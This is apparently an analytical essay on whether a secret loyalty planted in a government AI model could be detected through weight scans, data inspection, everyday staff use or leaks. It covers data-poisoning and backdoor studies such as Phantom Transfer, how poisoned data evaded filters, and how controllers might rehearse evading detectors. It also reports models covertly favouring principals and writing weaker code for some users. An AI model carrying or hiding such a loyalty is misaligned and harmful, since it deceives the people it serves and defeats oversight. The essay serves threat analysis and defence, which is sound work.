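Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced another scanner in February. The scanner looks for three internal signs of a backdoor. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it needs the model's files and works best when the hidden behavior is a fixed output. A secretly loyal model would write something different for every memo, so the scanner is poorly suited to finding one.

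Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparing a model's weights with the originals, and that no scan can prove a model safe (*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026).

### Examining the training data

Training data is easier to inspect than weights because people can read it. *AI Integrity* divides this work into filtering the data for tampered content and recording which data the developer used and where it came from.

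Reading a random sample is not a practical way to find planted documents in pre-training data. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, the 250 planted documents made up about one part in 625,000 of the text. If all documents were equally long, an inspector would have to read about 1.9 million of them for a 95 percent chance of seeing one that was planted. An AI monitor could read the whole collection, but it would still have to recognize the planted documents. The datasets for the last rounds of training are much smaller, and Lamerton and Roger's monitor found some of the tampered conversations in their data.

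Inspectors have a harder time with data that contains nothing objectionable. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to it. For example, training on strings of random numbers from a model with a preference for owls could give another model the same preference. The effect didn't carry over between different families of models, which made it less of a practical threat.

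Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect across model families in *Phantom Transfer*. They had one model write short answers to everyday requests while secretly favoring a target, such as Ronald Reagan, Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and removed every answer that gave the target away. The remaining answers looked like data for training a model to be brief. One describes an API, a connection between programs, as "A software intermediary." Other models trained on these answers came to favor the target.

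The researchers then tried 11 ways of cleaning the data. In some tests they told the filtering model how the attack worked and whom it favored. None of the main filters caught more than 6 percent of the tampered examples, and they flagged clean examples at about the same rate. The researchers also had another model reword every answer. After training on the Reagan data, GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favorite in answer to 80 percent of the relevant questions. That fell to 64 percent when the fully informed filter had screened the data first, and to 60 percent when the answers had been reworded.

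Even a classifier trained on real tampered examples for the same four targets stopped only the preference for Stalin.

A government inspector would know much less than these defenders did, so Phantom Transfer is strong evidence that reading the data can fail. But the paper didn't test human reviewers, and the preference it measured is slight. Naming Reagan as a favorite president is very different from quietly protecting his interests in a procurement file, and no experiment has shown that such innocent-looking data can teach a model to do the latter.

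An insider would also have to supply a large part of some training set for the attack to work. In most of the tests, the entire dataset was tampered with. Success depended on the share of tampered examples, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered for simple backdoors. Records of the data's origin are therefore useful. Even if an inspector sees nothing wrong with 50,000 short answers, they can still check who ordered them, which model wrote them, and what instructions it had.

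Auditors could sometimes detect the preference after training. When Draganov and colleagues asked the models direct questions, an AI judge flagged something odd in the ordinary version of the attack every time, but it also did so for an untouched model 30 percent of the time. Direct questions were much less effective on a version that favored Catholicism only when the user mentioned Reagan. Petri's scores barely distinguished either version from an untouched model.

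### Rehearsing the attack

Inspectors can train the kind of hidden behavior they suspect into a test model and study the traces it leaves. The Lazarus detector was developed this way. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes another example, in which researchers gave a clean model and a backdoored copy the same prompts, so any consistent difference in internal activity had to come from the backdoor.

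An inspector who suspected a loyalty to the defense minister could similarly train several copies of the program's model to favor him, several to favor other officials and several to favor nobody, then check which group the deployed model most resembles. She could also train a small model on a suspicious dataset and check whom its answers favor. Phantom Transfer worked on many kinds of models, which makes filtering harder but also means that a small model might reveal what the program's model would learn from the data.

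The rehearsal is only useful if it resembles the real attack. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that worked well on models trained one way often failed on models with the same hidden behaviors but different training. Averaged across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent on the hardest. An inspector who guesses the right principal but the wrong training method might learn to recognize traces that the real attack didn't leave.

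The controllers can practice evading the inspectors' detectors, much as they could with behavioral tests. But the inspectors examine the model after the controllers have finished with it, and they can re-examine stored weights with newer methods.

The advantage of rehearsal would shrink, but probably not disappear, in a single national program whose auditors have weaker AI than its controllers. Inspectors could still train copies of the program's model if they had the weights and enough computing power, but they might lack the skill to reproduce a loyalty that a more capable AI researcher had designed.

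Published experiments provide little evidence about auditors weaker than the model they inspect, because the auditing AI has usbeen more capable than the models under audit. Astra and Opus 5.5 examined models of at most 31 billion parameters and still missed many edits. The best-informed filter in *Phantom Transfer* was a newer model than the ones that wrote the data, and it missed nearly everything. Weaker auditors probably would not do better.

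### Checking one developer's model against another's

Banerjee suggests having models from different companies check each other, which would help inspectors. Another company's model can examine the weights, read the training data, or do the same work so that staff can compare the results.

A second auditor also catches some of what the first one misses. In the Lazarus test, Astra failed to identify about 27 percent of the edited models and Opus 5.5 about 44 percent. If their misses were unrelated, only about 12 percent of the edits would have escaped both. If Opus 5.5 also missed every edit that Astra missed, the figure would be 27 percent, no better than Astra alone. The actual figure is probably between these two, since an edit that is hard for one auditor to find is likely to be hard for the other.

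Models used as monitors can also be compromised, so their origin matters a great deal. If a national program had absorbed every domestic developer, its newest models might all descend from the same weights, and a secret loyalty in those weights could also be present in the monitor. Foreign models would be independent of the program's controllers, but a government could hardly send classified weights to another country's company. It could instead run a downloadable model on its own isolated network, or keep using models it had bought before the developers merged.

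These older and weaker models would be poor at finding a well-hidden change in the weights, but they could still be good at ordinary work. A model from 2026 can compare two contractors' bids, and it doesn't need to match the newest system to show that the newest system keeps choosing the same contractor. The loyal model might justify each choice better than the older one could criticize it, but a person reading a year of their disagreements would see that the loyal model's choices all favored that contractor.

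## Whether daily use by many staff would reveal it

Auditors can test a model in thousands of situations, or millions if they have the budget. Staff will eventually use it in far more, with real documents and problems that no tester thought of. People who doubt that the loyalty could stay hidden expect it to show at some point where its designer did not intend, and they expect someone who sees this to report it.

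### The argument as a formula

Let *m* be the share of sessions in which the loyalty visibly misfires, *d* the probability that a user who sees a misfire recognizes it as odd and reports it, and *N* the number of sessions. Each session then has a probability of *md* of producing a report. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *md*)^*N*

Assume that staff hold a million sessions a day, so *N* is 365 million a year, and that *d*, the chance that someone who sees a misfire reports it, is 1 percent. If the loyalty visibly misfires in one in 5 million sessions, staff would see about 73 misfires a year, and the chance of at least one report would be about 52 percent. If it misfires in one in a trillion sessions, that chance would be about 4 in a million.

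Both cases have the same number of staff with the same alertness, so they differ only in the misfire rate, which depends mostly on the model's type of loyalty. Skeptics who point to the size of the workforce are therefore leaving out the misfire rate, which matters most.

### How many sessions a government has

The US military's GenAI.mil platform had fewer than a million sessions a day in early 2026. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) cites a Pentagon post from May that reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts. The platform had been running for about five and a half months, so the yearly rate was roughly 130 million prompts. A session usually includes several prompts. If the average was five, which is a guess, there were about 25 million sessions a year.

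Use has grown quickly. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million personnel were using the platform and that there had been just 80,000 AI users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that by late September a senior official had claimed that weekly figure. Only 1.7 million people had used the platform at all by August 31, so either use jumped after ChatGPT and Grok arrived or officials count users in different ways. If 2 million people a week held an average of 3.5 sessions each, the total would be about 365 million sessions a year.

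But those users choose among several companies' models, so a secretly loyal model would handle only some of the sessions. The figures also leave out the classified networks, which presumably have far fewer users.

If the ten thousand cleared staff in the hypothetical program each ran ten sessions a day for 250 working days, they would also run 25 million sessions a year. The table shows the chance of at least one report in a year, with *d* still at 1 percent.

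| Share of sessions with a visible misfire | 25 million sessions | 365 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 2 in 1 million | 39% | 99.9% |
| 2 in 10 million | 5% | 52% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 4 million | 4 in 1 million |

The number of staff matters most in the middle rows of the table, because even a small staff will probably notice a loyalty that misfires often, and even the whole US military probably won't notice one that almost never misfires.

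### What determines the misfire rate

A well-made password backdoor could belong in the bottom row, because staff will almost never type the password by accident. A loyalty that activates in a certain kind of situation is harder to confine, since real situations often resemble each other. Lamerton and Roger's models misfired in about 2 percent of test conversations that were about the right politician but didn't meet the activation condition. If one government session in 10,000 were a near miss of this kind, the loyalty would misfire at that rate in about 2 of every million sessions.

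The controllers would have trouble finding out which row applies to their model. If they run *n* test conversations and see no misfires, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 2 in 10 million with that confidence would take 15 million clean conversations that closely resembled the staff's real work. Showing that it is below one in a trillion would take 3 trillion. With a password, they can rely on the design instead, but they can't do that with a loyalty that depends on the model's judgment. A cautious principal might find this uncertainty more discouraging than a known 52 percent risk.

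A broadly loyal model would favor its principal in many more sessions, but it could do so only slightly each time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that when a staffer asks a model for policy options, one of them has to appear first. A user who sees the principal's preferred option at the top of the list has no reason to report it.

Suppose a model with a broad loyalty slants one reply in a thousand, and users recognize and report only one in 100,000 of the slanted replies. The chance of at least one report within a year is about 22 percent with 25 million sessions and 97 percent with 365 million. Subtlety greatly helps the principal, but even this much may not keep the loyalty hidden in a very large workforce.

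The formula omits cases where the loyalty works as intended. If the model shields a minister in a contract review, the analyst who requested it still reads the result, and she may know the contract well enough to notice what the model left out.

Real sessions also aren't independent. People in the same office ask similar questions, so misfires would tend to cluster. If all 73 misfires in the first example reached one team whose chief dismisses complaints about the model, the chance of a report would be well below 52 percent. It would be much higher if they reached a team that checks every reply against the original documents.

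The hardest value to estimate is *d*. Staff know that these tools make mistakes, and Vincent describes their output as "convincing but not always correct". Someone who gets a strange answer will probably try again or write the paragraph herself. Even an estimate of 1 percent may be too high when a reply is only slightly too favorable to someone.

### What happened with Grok

Three incidents in 2025 involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, show how quickly users can notice a model favoring someone or pushing a political message.

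In February, users found that Grok's standing instructions told it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without approval and that the company reversed it once users pointed it out.

In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed the same day. xAI said the next day that somebody had made an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions early on May 14, but did not name the person. The company promised to publish the instructions, set up round-the-clock monitoring and stop employees from changing the instructions without review.

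The third incident, in July, was Grok's habit of searching for Musk's posts to find out his views. Users noticed within about a day of Grok 4's release. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behavior by asking Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. He found nothing in its instructions telling it to look up Musk's views, and thought the behavior was probably unintended.

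xAI gave a similar explanation a few days later. Asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that as an AI it had none, but it knew that xAI had made it, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI said it had changed the instructions to stop this.

All three incidents support the skeptics, since ordinary users noticed the problem without special access. But Grok was very easy to catch. In May it misfired in so many conversations that it would belong above the top row of the table. In July it displayed its searches, so users could see Musk's name in them. Anyone could also repeat a question and post the result, so strangers could confirm each other's suspicions within minutes. Two of the three incidents also involved written instructions, not a change to the weights.

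### A half-second delay

The XZ Utils backdoor is better evidence for the skeptics in one respect, because its maker worked hard to hide it. XZ Utils is a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the volunteer who maintained it, then hid a backdoor in versions released in February and March 2024. On some systems, a person with a secret key could have used the backdoor to run commands remotely.

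Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were using a surprising amount of processing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on March 29, about five weeks after the first tampered version came out. By then the tampered code had reached mostly test versions of Linux systems and few of the stable versions that large organizations run.

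Freund caught the backdoor through a side effect, although it would not have let anyone in without the key. Skeptics can therefore argue that even a perfect password doesn't guarantee secrecy, because the hidden mechanism may disturb something else. In a language model, the side effect might be a small loss of accuracy on an unrelated task, or longer reasoning when a certain official's name comes up.

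But changing a model's weights without changing its size or structure doesn't slow each step of its computation, so the controllers could avoid the kind of clue that Freund found. Freund could also inspect the software and measure what his machine was doing, which a clerk typing into a government chat window can't do. Even so, he said that finding the backdoor took a lot of coincidences.

The four incidents show that wide use can expose a hidden change, sometimes very quickly. We can't estimate from them what share of hidden behaviors users find, because nobody can count the ones that are still hidden. These four could be all there were, or four out of forty. Looking only at known cases can make discovery seem more likely than it is.

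### When the model's work depends on who is asking

Even if someone does notice, there is another difficulty. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm and large US government contractor, ran into it when testing whether AI models write worse code for American officials. Its report *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The testers gave each model the same programming tasks but changed the description of the user.

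When the instructions said the code was for a US federal agency, the vulnerability score of code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130 percent. The score rose by 20 percent for MiniMax M2.5 and 5 percent for DeepSeek V4-Pro, and did not change for Kimi K2.5. Claude's score fell by 18 percent, meaning its code became safer. The flawed code looked sound, and the firm found no obvious backdoors in it.

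This is close to what a tester would expect from a model secretly loyal to China, but Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. The makers of the Chinese models did not respond to Fox News's request for comment.

Booz Allen itself mentions other possible explanations, such as training data shaped by Chinese government controls and the methods developers use to steer a model's answers. In one of its examples, a military programming task, MiniMax reasoned that its rules disallowed military work but wrote the code anyway, with more bugs than usual. That looks more like a model handling a general rule badly than a plan to weaken American software, although the flaws would be just as dangerous.

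The numbers are also less reliable than they look. According to the technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, the study included 3,389 runs, but the testers could score only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because the models refused so many tasks. If those were spread evenly over the five models and 27 user descriptions, each combination would have seven or eight scored runs. The firm repeated its key tests up to 15 times, but it gives no margins of error for the percentages. It also has a commercial interest, since it uses the report to promote its ability to evaluate foreign models.

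According to the appendix, every Chinese model always refused politically sensitive tasks about China but accepted matching tasks about Russia. That is hard to reconcile with the firm's own chart, where no model's average refusal rate is above 80 percent. The contrast between China and Russia still suggests that the models were not simply refusing to work for the US government. But it could come from China's published rules on political content rather than a secret loyalty.

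If the effect on code is real, government staff would have great difficulty noticing it, because a programmer who receives one flawed file can't know that the model would have written a better one for somebody else. Booz Allen stresses that its findings describe averages and do not predict any single answer. It notes that CrowdStrike's earlier *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* found the same kind of pattern.

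A government's employees all describe themselves as government employees, so if a model gave every one of them worse code, they would have nothing to compare it with, even over millions of sessions. Booz Allen could see the difference only because it also posed as other users. A loyalty that favors one minister over another is easier to notice in this respect, because some staff work with both ministers' files.

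### Accidental favoritism as cover

One argument is that models may come to favor their makers or leaders by accident, so people who caused this deliberately could more easily pass it off as unintended.

A model could become loyal to its maker or the company's leader in several ways. It can identify its maker, and it was trained on a huge number of stories in which loyal servants look after their masters, so it may copy that pattern. Training might also reward answers that please the company's leadership, and the model could learn to favor the leader instead of giving good answers. Grok 4's searches for Musk's views show how little it takes, since by xAI's account the model only needed information about which company made it.

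Favoritism is easier to explain as an accident when it benefits someone famous. A head of state appears so often in the training data that some bias toward him would not be surprising. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 20 in every 100 government models would favor him by accident and one in 100 would do so because of a secret loyalty. An investigator who finds such favoritism should then put the chance of a secret loyalty at about 5 percent (1 in 21). For an obscure deputy director, accidental favoritism might be as rare as the deliberate kind, and the chance would be about 50 percent.

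A model that praises the minister to everyone has probably picked up a bias. Helping him only when no auditor seems to be watching is much more suspicious, because ordinary training is less likely to produce that behavior. The controllers might claim that the model learned it from conversations that leaked into the training data from a research project on secret loyalties, but investigators could check whether the project existed and what it had produced.

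An official's response to the discovery is also evidence of whether he is guilty. If the model favors him by accident, he has little to lose by supporting an investigation and good reason to want one, since the model's behavior makes him look guilty. A guilty official might instead order a quick fix that removes the visible behavior but leaves the rest of the loyalty in place. His staff would then see the behavior stop, and he would appear to have acted responsibly.

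### Comparing notes

One person's evidence will usually be too weak to start an investigation, so detection depends heavily on whether staff can combine their observations. Suppose an unbiased model would favor a certain official in half of all close cases, and each of 200 analysts sees five such cases, with the model favoring him in three. No analyst would be alarmed, because an unbiased model would favor him in at least three of five cases half the time. But together they have seen 600 favorable results in 1,000 cases, and the probability that an unbiased model would produce at least that many is less than one in a billion.

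Grok's users pooled their evidence by posting screenshots. An analyst on a classified network can't do this, and a colleague at the next desk may lack the need-to-know to see the document she was using. She might mention over lunch that the model seems lenient toward the official, but she couldn't show the exchange to someone on a less secure network. Two teams could see the same pattern for a year without either learning that the other had seen it.

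Staff who are allowed to compare replies may still struggle to interpret them. CDO Magazine reports that GenAI.mil keeps chat histories, lets users supply their own documents and had taken in more than 6.9 million uploads by May. Two people can therefore get different answers to the same question because the model is working from different material. An employee who suspected the model would first have to rule out this explanation, and her colleagues might reasonably accept it.

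Outsiders can help expose the loyalty if it was already in the supplier's commercial model. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that congressional offices largely use the same commercial products as the public, so people with no clearance could encounter the same behavior and discuss it openly. Outsiders would not encounter a loyalty that the controllers added only to a classified copy.

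Staff with access to that copy could still test it by inventing bids, swapping the contractors' names, and counting which contractor wins. They could ask colleagues in other offices to do the same. The replies would contain no classified facts, although the program's rules might restrict where staff could discuss them. If the model broadly favored one contractor, a few dozen people could probably establish that in an afternoon.

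## Whether someone would leak it

People can leak only what they know or suspect, and a clearance doesn't mean an employee knows a particular secret. Suppose a program has ten thousand cleared staff, and four of them install a secret loyalty in the model. Those four could confess, but the other 9,996 could at most report a suspicion, and only if the model's behavior, the logs or a colleague's carelessness had made them suspicious.

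Skeptics who expect somebody to talk are often thinking of the ten thousand cleared staff, while proponents are thinking of the four people who know about the loyalty. The relevant number is somewhere in between, because it also includes people who could find out, such as an engineer who wonders why the weights changed over a weekend.

### A formula for keeping secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple mathematical model of how long a conspiracy can last. He wanted to show that hoaxes such as a faked moon landing would involve too many people to stay hidden. He assumed that each person who knows has the same small chance, *p*, of exposing the secret in any year, whether by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough to end it. If *N* people know, the expected number of failures per year is

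φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

and the chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is

*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*φ)

To estimate *p*, Grimes used three secrets that had come out, and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was. One was PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) program for collecting internet communications. Grimes counted 30,000 people over six years, which gave a rate of about 4.1 in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated, gave 4.2 in a million. A scandal over unsound forensic evidence at the FBI gave 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest of the three rates, to be generous to the conspirators.

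The table applies the formula to a secret that has to last ten years.

| People who know | Chance of a leak at the lowest rate | Chance of a leak at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 5,000 | 18% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 97% | Almost 100% |

Ten people would probably keep the secret at either the lowest or the highest rate, which supports the proponents' case. With thousands of people, the chance of a leak depends heavily on the rate. If all ten thousand cleared staff knew, it would be 33 percent at the lowest rate and almost 100 percent at the highest.

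### How far to trust the numbers

Grimes also modeled groups that shrink as their members die, but his original curves for these groups were wrong. They showed the chance that the secret had come out rising for a few decades and then falling. That chance can't fall, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. A reader's comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), compared the fall to dead patients coming back to life.

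Grimes accepted the point and published a *Correction* (2016). The corrected formula adds up the changing risk over the whole period:

*L* = 1 − e^(−∫φ(*s*) d*s*), with the integral running from 0 to *t*

When the number of people stays the same, the corrected formula reduces to the original, so the table above is unaffected. The correction means that deaths among people hiding a loyalty can make the risk grow more slowly but can't lower it. Their group might also grow, because they may need new accomplices to reinstall the loyalty after an update.

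The leak rate is much less reliable than the formula. Another commenter objected that three cases can't establish a general rate when the rate in one is more than 50 times that in the other two. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

The number of people who knew in each case is also unclear. Grimes acknowledges that 30,000 was the NSA's entire staff and that probably far fewer knew about PRISM. If only 300 did, the leak rate per person would be about a hundred times higher, and a group of ten would have a 4 percent chance of a leak in ten years.

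But all three secrets came out, and using only leaked secrets biases the estimated risk upward. The Grok and XZ Utils incidents have the same selection problem. Suppose there were 100 secret programs, each known to 500 people, and ten of them had leaked after six years. Grimes's method, applied to one of those ten, would assume that such a program has an even chance of leaking by then. The true chance is one in ten, so the method would overstate the yearly risk per person about sevenfold. Grimes concedes that this bias is possible but thinks his cautious choices elsewhere outweigh it.

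Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, centers his criticism on the selection problem. He also objects that Grimes counted only 25 years of the Tuskegee study, starting when penicillin became available, although officials had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting all 40 years would lower the Tuskegee rate from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million.

The formula therefore helps show how the risk grows with more people and more time, but its percentages are little better than guesses.

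Two of Hagen's other criticisms matter more for a secret loyalty. The first, which he takes partly from the philosopher Dentith, is that the people who exposed Grimes's three secrets were not conspirators. They worked at the institutions involved, found out what was going on and objected. So the four people who installed a loyalty would have to worry that colleagues they had never told might discover it and expose it.

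Hagen also objects that a leak often isn't enough. People had raised the alarm about the Tuskegee study before 1972 without success, and the FBI's whistleblower spent years writing to superiors who ignored him. Some of Hagen's examples are weaker, such as the supposed confessions about the Kennedy assassination, which may be false. But false confessions are part of the problem, because they give the public a reason to doubt true ones.

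### Four secrets compared

Four histories give a better idea of what happens to government secrets. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines, and Dual_EC_DRBG was a random number generator that the US government recommended despite a probable backdoor.

| Secret | Who knew | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A small share of its roughly 485,000 wartime workers | About three years, though Soviet spies knew much earlier | The US government announced it |
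| Warrantless surveillance | Officials and NSA staff with special permission | About four years | Officials talked to reporters |
| PRISM | An unknown share of the NSA's staff | About six years | Edward Snowden copied documents |
| Crypto AG | A few people at the company, plus intelligence officers | About 25 years until detailed press reports, and 50 until proof | Reporters obtained a secret official history |
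| Dual_EC_DRBG | Unknown | About one year until public suspicion, and seven until stronger evidence | Outside experts studied it, and later Snowden's documents supported them |

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the most obvious example of a huge workforce that didn't know the secret it was working on. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, finds that it had 125,310 employees at its peak. Because turnover was high, he estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945, or roughly one American in 250.

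Few Manhattan Project workers knew what they were making. The Nuclear Museum says construction workers and junior engineers usually had red or blue badges and learned only what their jobs required, while senior scientists with white badges generally knew that the goal was a bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, many workers found out from radio reports about the bombing of Hiroshima.

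This strongly supports the proponents' point about headcounts. A person can spend two years operating a machine that enriches uranium without learning what the uranium is for, and an analyst could similarly use a secretly loyal model every day without knowing whom it serves. The comparison isn't exact, because the analyst sees what the model writes, while the machine's operator never saw the bomb.

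The Manhattan Project also leaked often. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, security agents handled over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943, for example, several ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

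None of the leaks revealed the project to the public. Agents traced them to their sources and usually reprimanded the person responsible. The project's official history attributes its secrecy largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. People who had made an AI model secretly loyal to one official could hardly appeal to those feelings if a colleague found out, but they could tell her the matter was classified and ask her to drop it.

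### Spies knew before Congress

Manhattan Project officials kept the bomb secret from Germany and Japan, which heard only rumors, but not from the Soviet Union. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Energy Department history, Soviet intelligence heard in September 1941 that the British and Americans were discussing a bomb, almost a year before the Army set up the project. In April 1942, a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, warned Stalin after noticing that British and American scientists had largely stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

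The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the Army machinist David Greenglass all passed secrets to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bombs. None of them knew that the others were spying. OSTI says most of the Manhattan Project's spies were volunteers who acted out of political conviction. The Soviet Union probably got its own bomb at least 12 to 18 months earlier because of the spying.

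Oscar Seborer, an Army technician, was a fourth spy at Los Alamos. The FBI learned about him in 1955, but the public did not learn of his leak until 2019, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Four spies is a lot for Los Alamos, where Wellerstein puts the workforce at a couple of thousand people at most. Four among 2,000 people in about three years works out to one spy a year for every 1,500 people, more than 150 times Grimes's lowest rate. At that rate, a group of ten would have about a 6 percent chance of a leak in ten years. The rate may not apply elsewhere, because the Soviet Union had an unusually large spy network and many sympathizers in the United States. Still, skeptics can fairly say that Grimes's best case for conspirators is too generous.

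Congress knew much less than Stalin did. Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* describes how congressional leaders got $800 million for the bomb through Congress when only seven or eight members knew what the money was for. One of them apparently told a reporter, but House Speaker Sam Rayburn appealed to the reporter's patriotism and asked him not to write about it.

In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, came across a mysterious plant in Washington State. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked him to leave it alone, and he did. Truman learned the full story only after he became president in April 1945.

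Patterson (1945), a senior War Department official, told Stimson in a memo that he and General George Marshall had discussed the project with a House subcommittee in closed sessions, but only in general terms. He added that members of Congress had also heard a good deal about it from their constituents. Despite these rumors, most members could not have said what the project was.

This history suggests that a leak about a secret loyalty might not help the people whom the loyalty harms. A foreign intelligence service that learned of the loyalty would have little reason to announce it. The service could blackmail the principal, or imitate the signal that activates the loyalty and use the model for its own purposes. The cleared staff, the legislature and the public would know no more than before.

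### Warrantless surveillance

In October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect some Americans' communications without the usual court warrants. This became known as the President's Surveillance Program. To learn about it, officials needed specific permission on top of their clearance, which was called being "read in".

The White House kept this list short where it could. Only six people in the office of the secretary of defense ever had access, including two secretaries, according to a declassified annex by the Inspectors General (2009) who reviewed the program. The total was much larger because NSA staff had to run the program. *Bush surveillance program was massive*, a news story copied to the Infowarrior mailing list, reports that David Addington, an aide to Vice President Dick Cheney, could personally decide who in the administration was given access.

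The program stayed secret for about four years, until James Risen and Eric Lichtblau revealed it in the *New York Times* in December 2005, citing nearly a dozen current and former officials. One of their early sources was Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who had not been briefed on it. He had noticed that some wiretap requests were going through an unusual channel, and when he asked about them, a colleague suggested that whatever was behind them was probably illegal. Tamm called the *Times* from a pay phone in 2004.

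Tamm is probably the skeptics' best example, because he learned of the program through its effect on his ordinary work. A secret loyalty might leave similar traces, such as a safety test canceled without explanation or an unscheduled training run. People who noticed these traces could tell a reporter that something was wrong without understanding the loyalty.

But the *Times* held the story for more than a year after the White House argued that publishing it would endanger national security. Bush won reelection in the meantime. A principal who wanted a loyal model only to get through an election or award a contract might not mind if the story came out a year later.

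Many details stayed secret after the story appeared. EPIC's *Inspector Generals Release Report on President's Surveillance Program* (2009) recounts that the privacy group asked for the program's legal opinions in December 2005 and had to sue for them. The attorney general released several related memos only in March 2009.

### Snowden and the value of proof

PRISM began in 2007, after Congress changed the law, and collected communications from large internet companies. Edward Snowden, then a contractor working for Booz Allen, revealed it in June 2013 by giving journalists many NSA documents.

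Others had tried to warn the public about NSA surveillance before Snowden. Hagen points to Mark Klein, an AT&T technician who said in 2006 that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also came forward. The press covered some of what they said, but the warnings had little effect, and the government prosecuted Drake. Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded because he brought proof.

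Both sides can use this case. Skeptics can say that one contractor out of tens of thousands of people was enough to cause the leak, and that he could copy the documents because he had wide access to the agency's computer systems. Proponents can say that thousands of his colleagues stayed silent for years. Many of them presumably thought the program was lawful and useful, since a court supervised it and some members of Congress knew about it. An employee who discovered that a model was secretly loyal to one official would have much less reason to think this was legitimate.

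### Crypto AG

For much of the Cold War, governments around the world bought cipher machines from Crypto AG to protect their diplomatic and military messages. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. They had its machines designed so that the agencies could read many customers' messages. Greg Miller revealed the full story in the *Washington Post* in February 2020, together with German and Swiss broadcasters, after obtaining the CIA's classified history of the operation.

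This is the closest of the four histories to a secret loyalty. The machines did their ordinary job well enough to sell in more than 100 countries, but they also served an owner the customers didn't know about. The company had more than 250 employees in the 1970s, and only a few executives and advisers knew who owned it and why.

Some engineers grew suspicious because they understood the machines. Peter Frutiger had long suspected a link with German intelligence, and after Syria complained, he apparently fixed the weaknesses in its machines. The NSA noticed it could no longer read Syrian messages, and the company's chief executive fired Frutiger in 1977. The next year the company hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer so talented that the NSA worried she would work out the secret. She and a colleague found weaknesses in the company's designs and built a stronger one, but managers blocked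 it after a small number of machines had shipped.

These engineers were in much the same position as technical staff in a government program would be. They could examine the product and found something wrong with it, but a weak cipher can also result from bad design. Managers could overrule them or fire them without explaining why. Their suspicions did not become a public scandal for many years.

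The scandal began when Iran arrested Hans Buehler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing about the operation, in 1992 and held him for nine months. After his release he began to ask why he had been arrested, and former colleagues told Swiss journalists about their suspicions. In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* published a detailed account of the NSA's links to the company, but Crypto AG denied all the allegations.

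The customers had read credible reports that their machines were rigged, but without proof, at least some of them remained customers. Some governments stopped buying the machines for a while, but according to the CIA's history, Iran resumed its purchases almost immediately. The BND left the operation in 1993, and the CIA kept it going until 2018.

The affair also shows that a secret can stay within a government that has discovered it. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that the country's intelligence service had known about the foreign ownership since 1993. The Swiss cabinet did not get a formal account until late 2019.

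Crypto AG is therefore strong evidence for the proponents, but its owners couldn't prevent competent engineers from noticing the flaw. Their control of the company, its hiring and its answers to the press only let them keep those discoveries from having any effect.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption needs random numbers, because anyone who can predict them may be able to work out the secret keys. In 2006, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended four ways to generate random numbers. One of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

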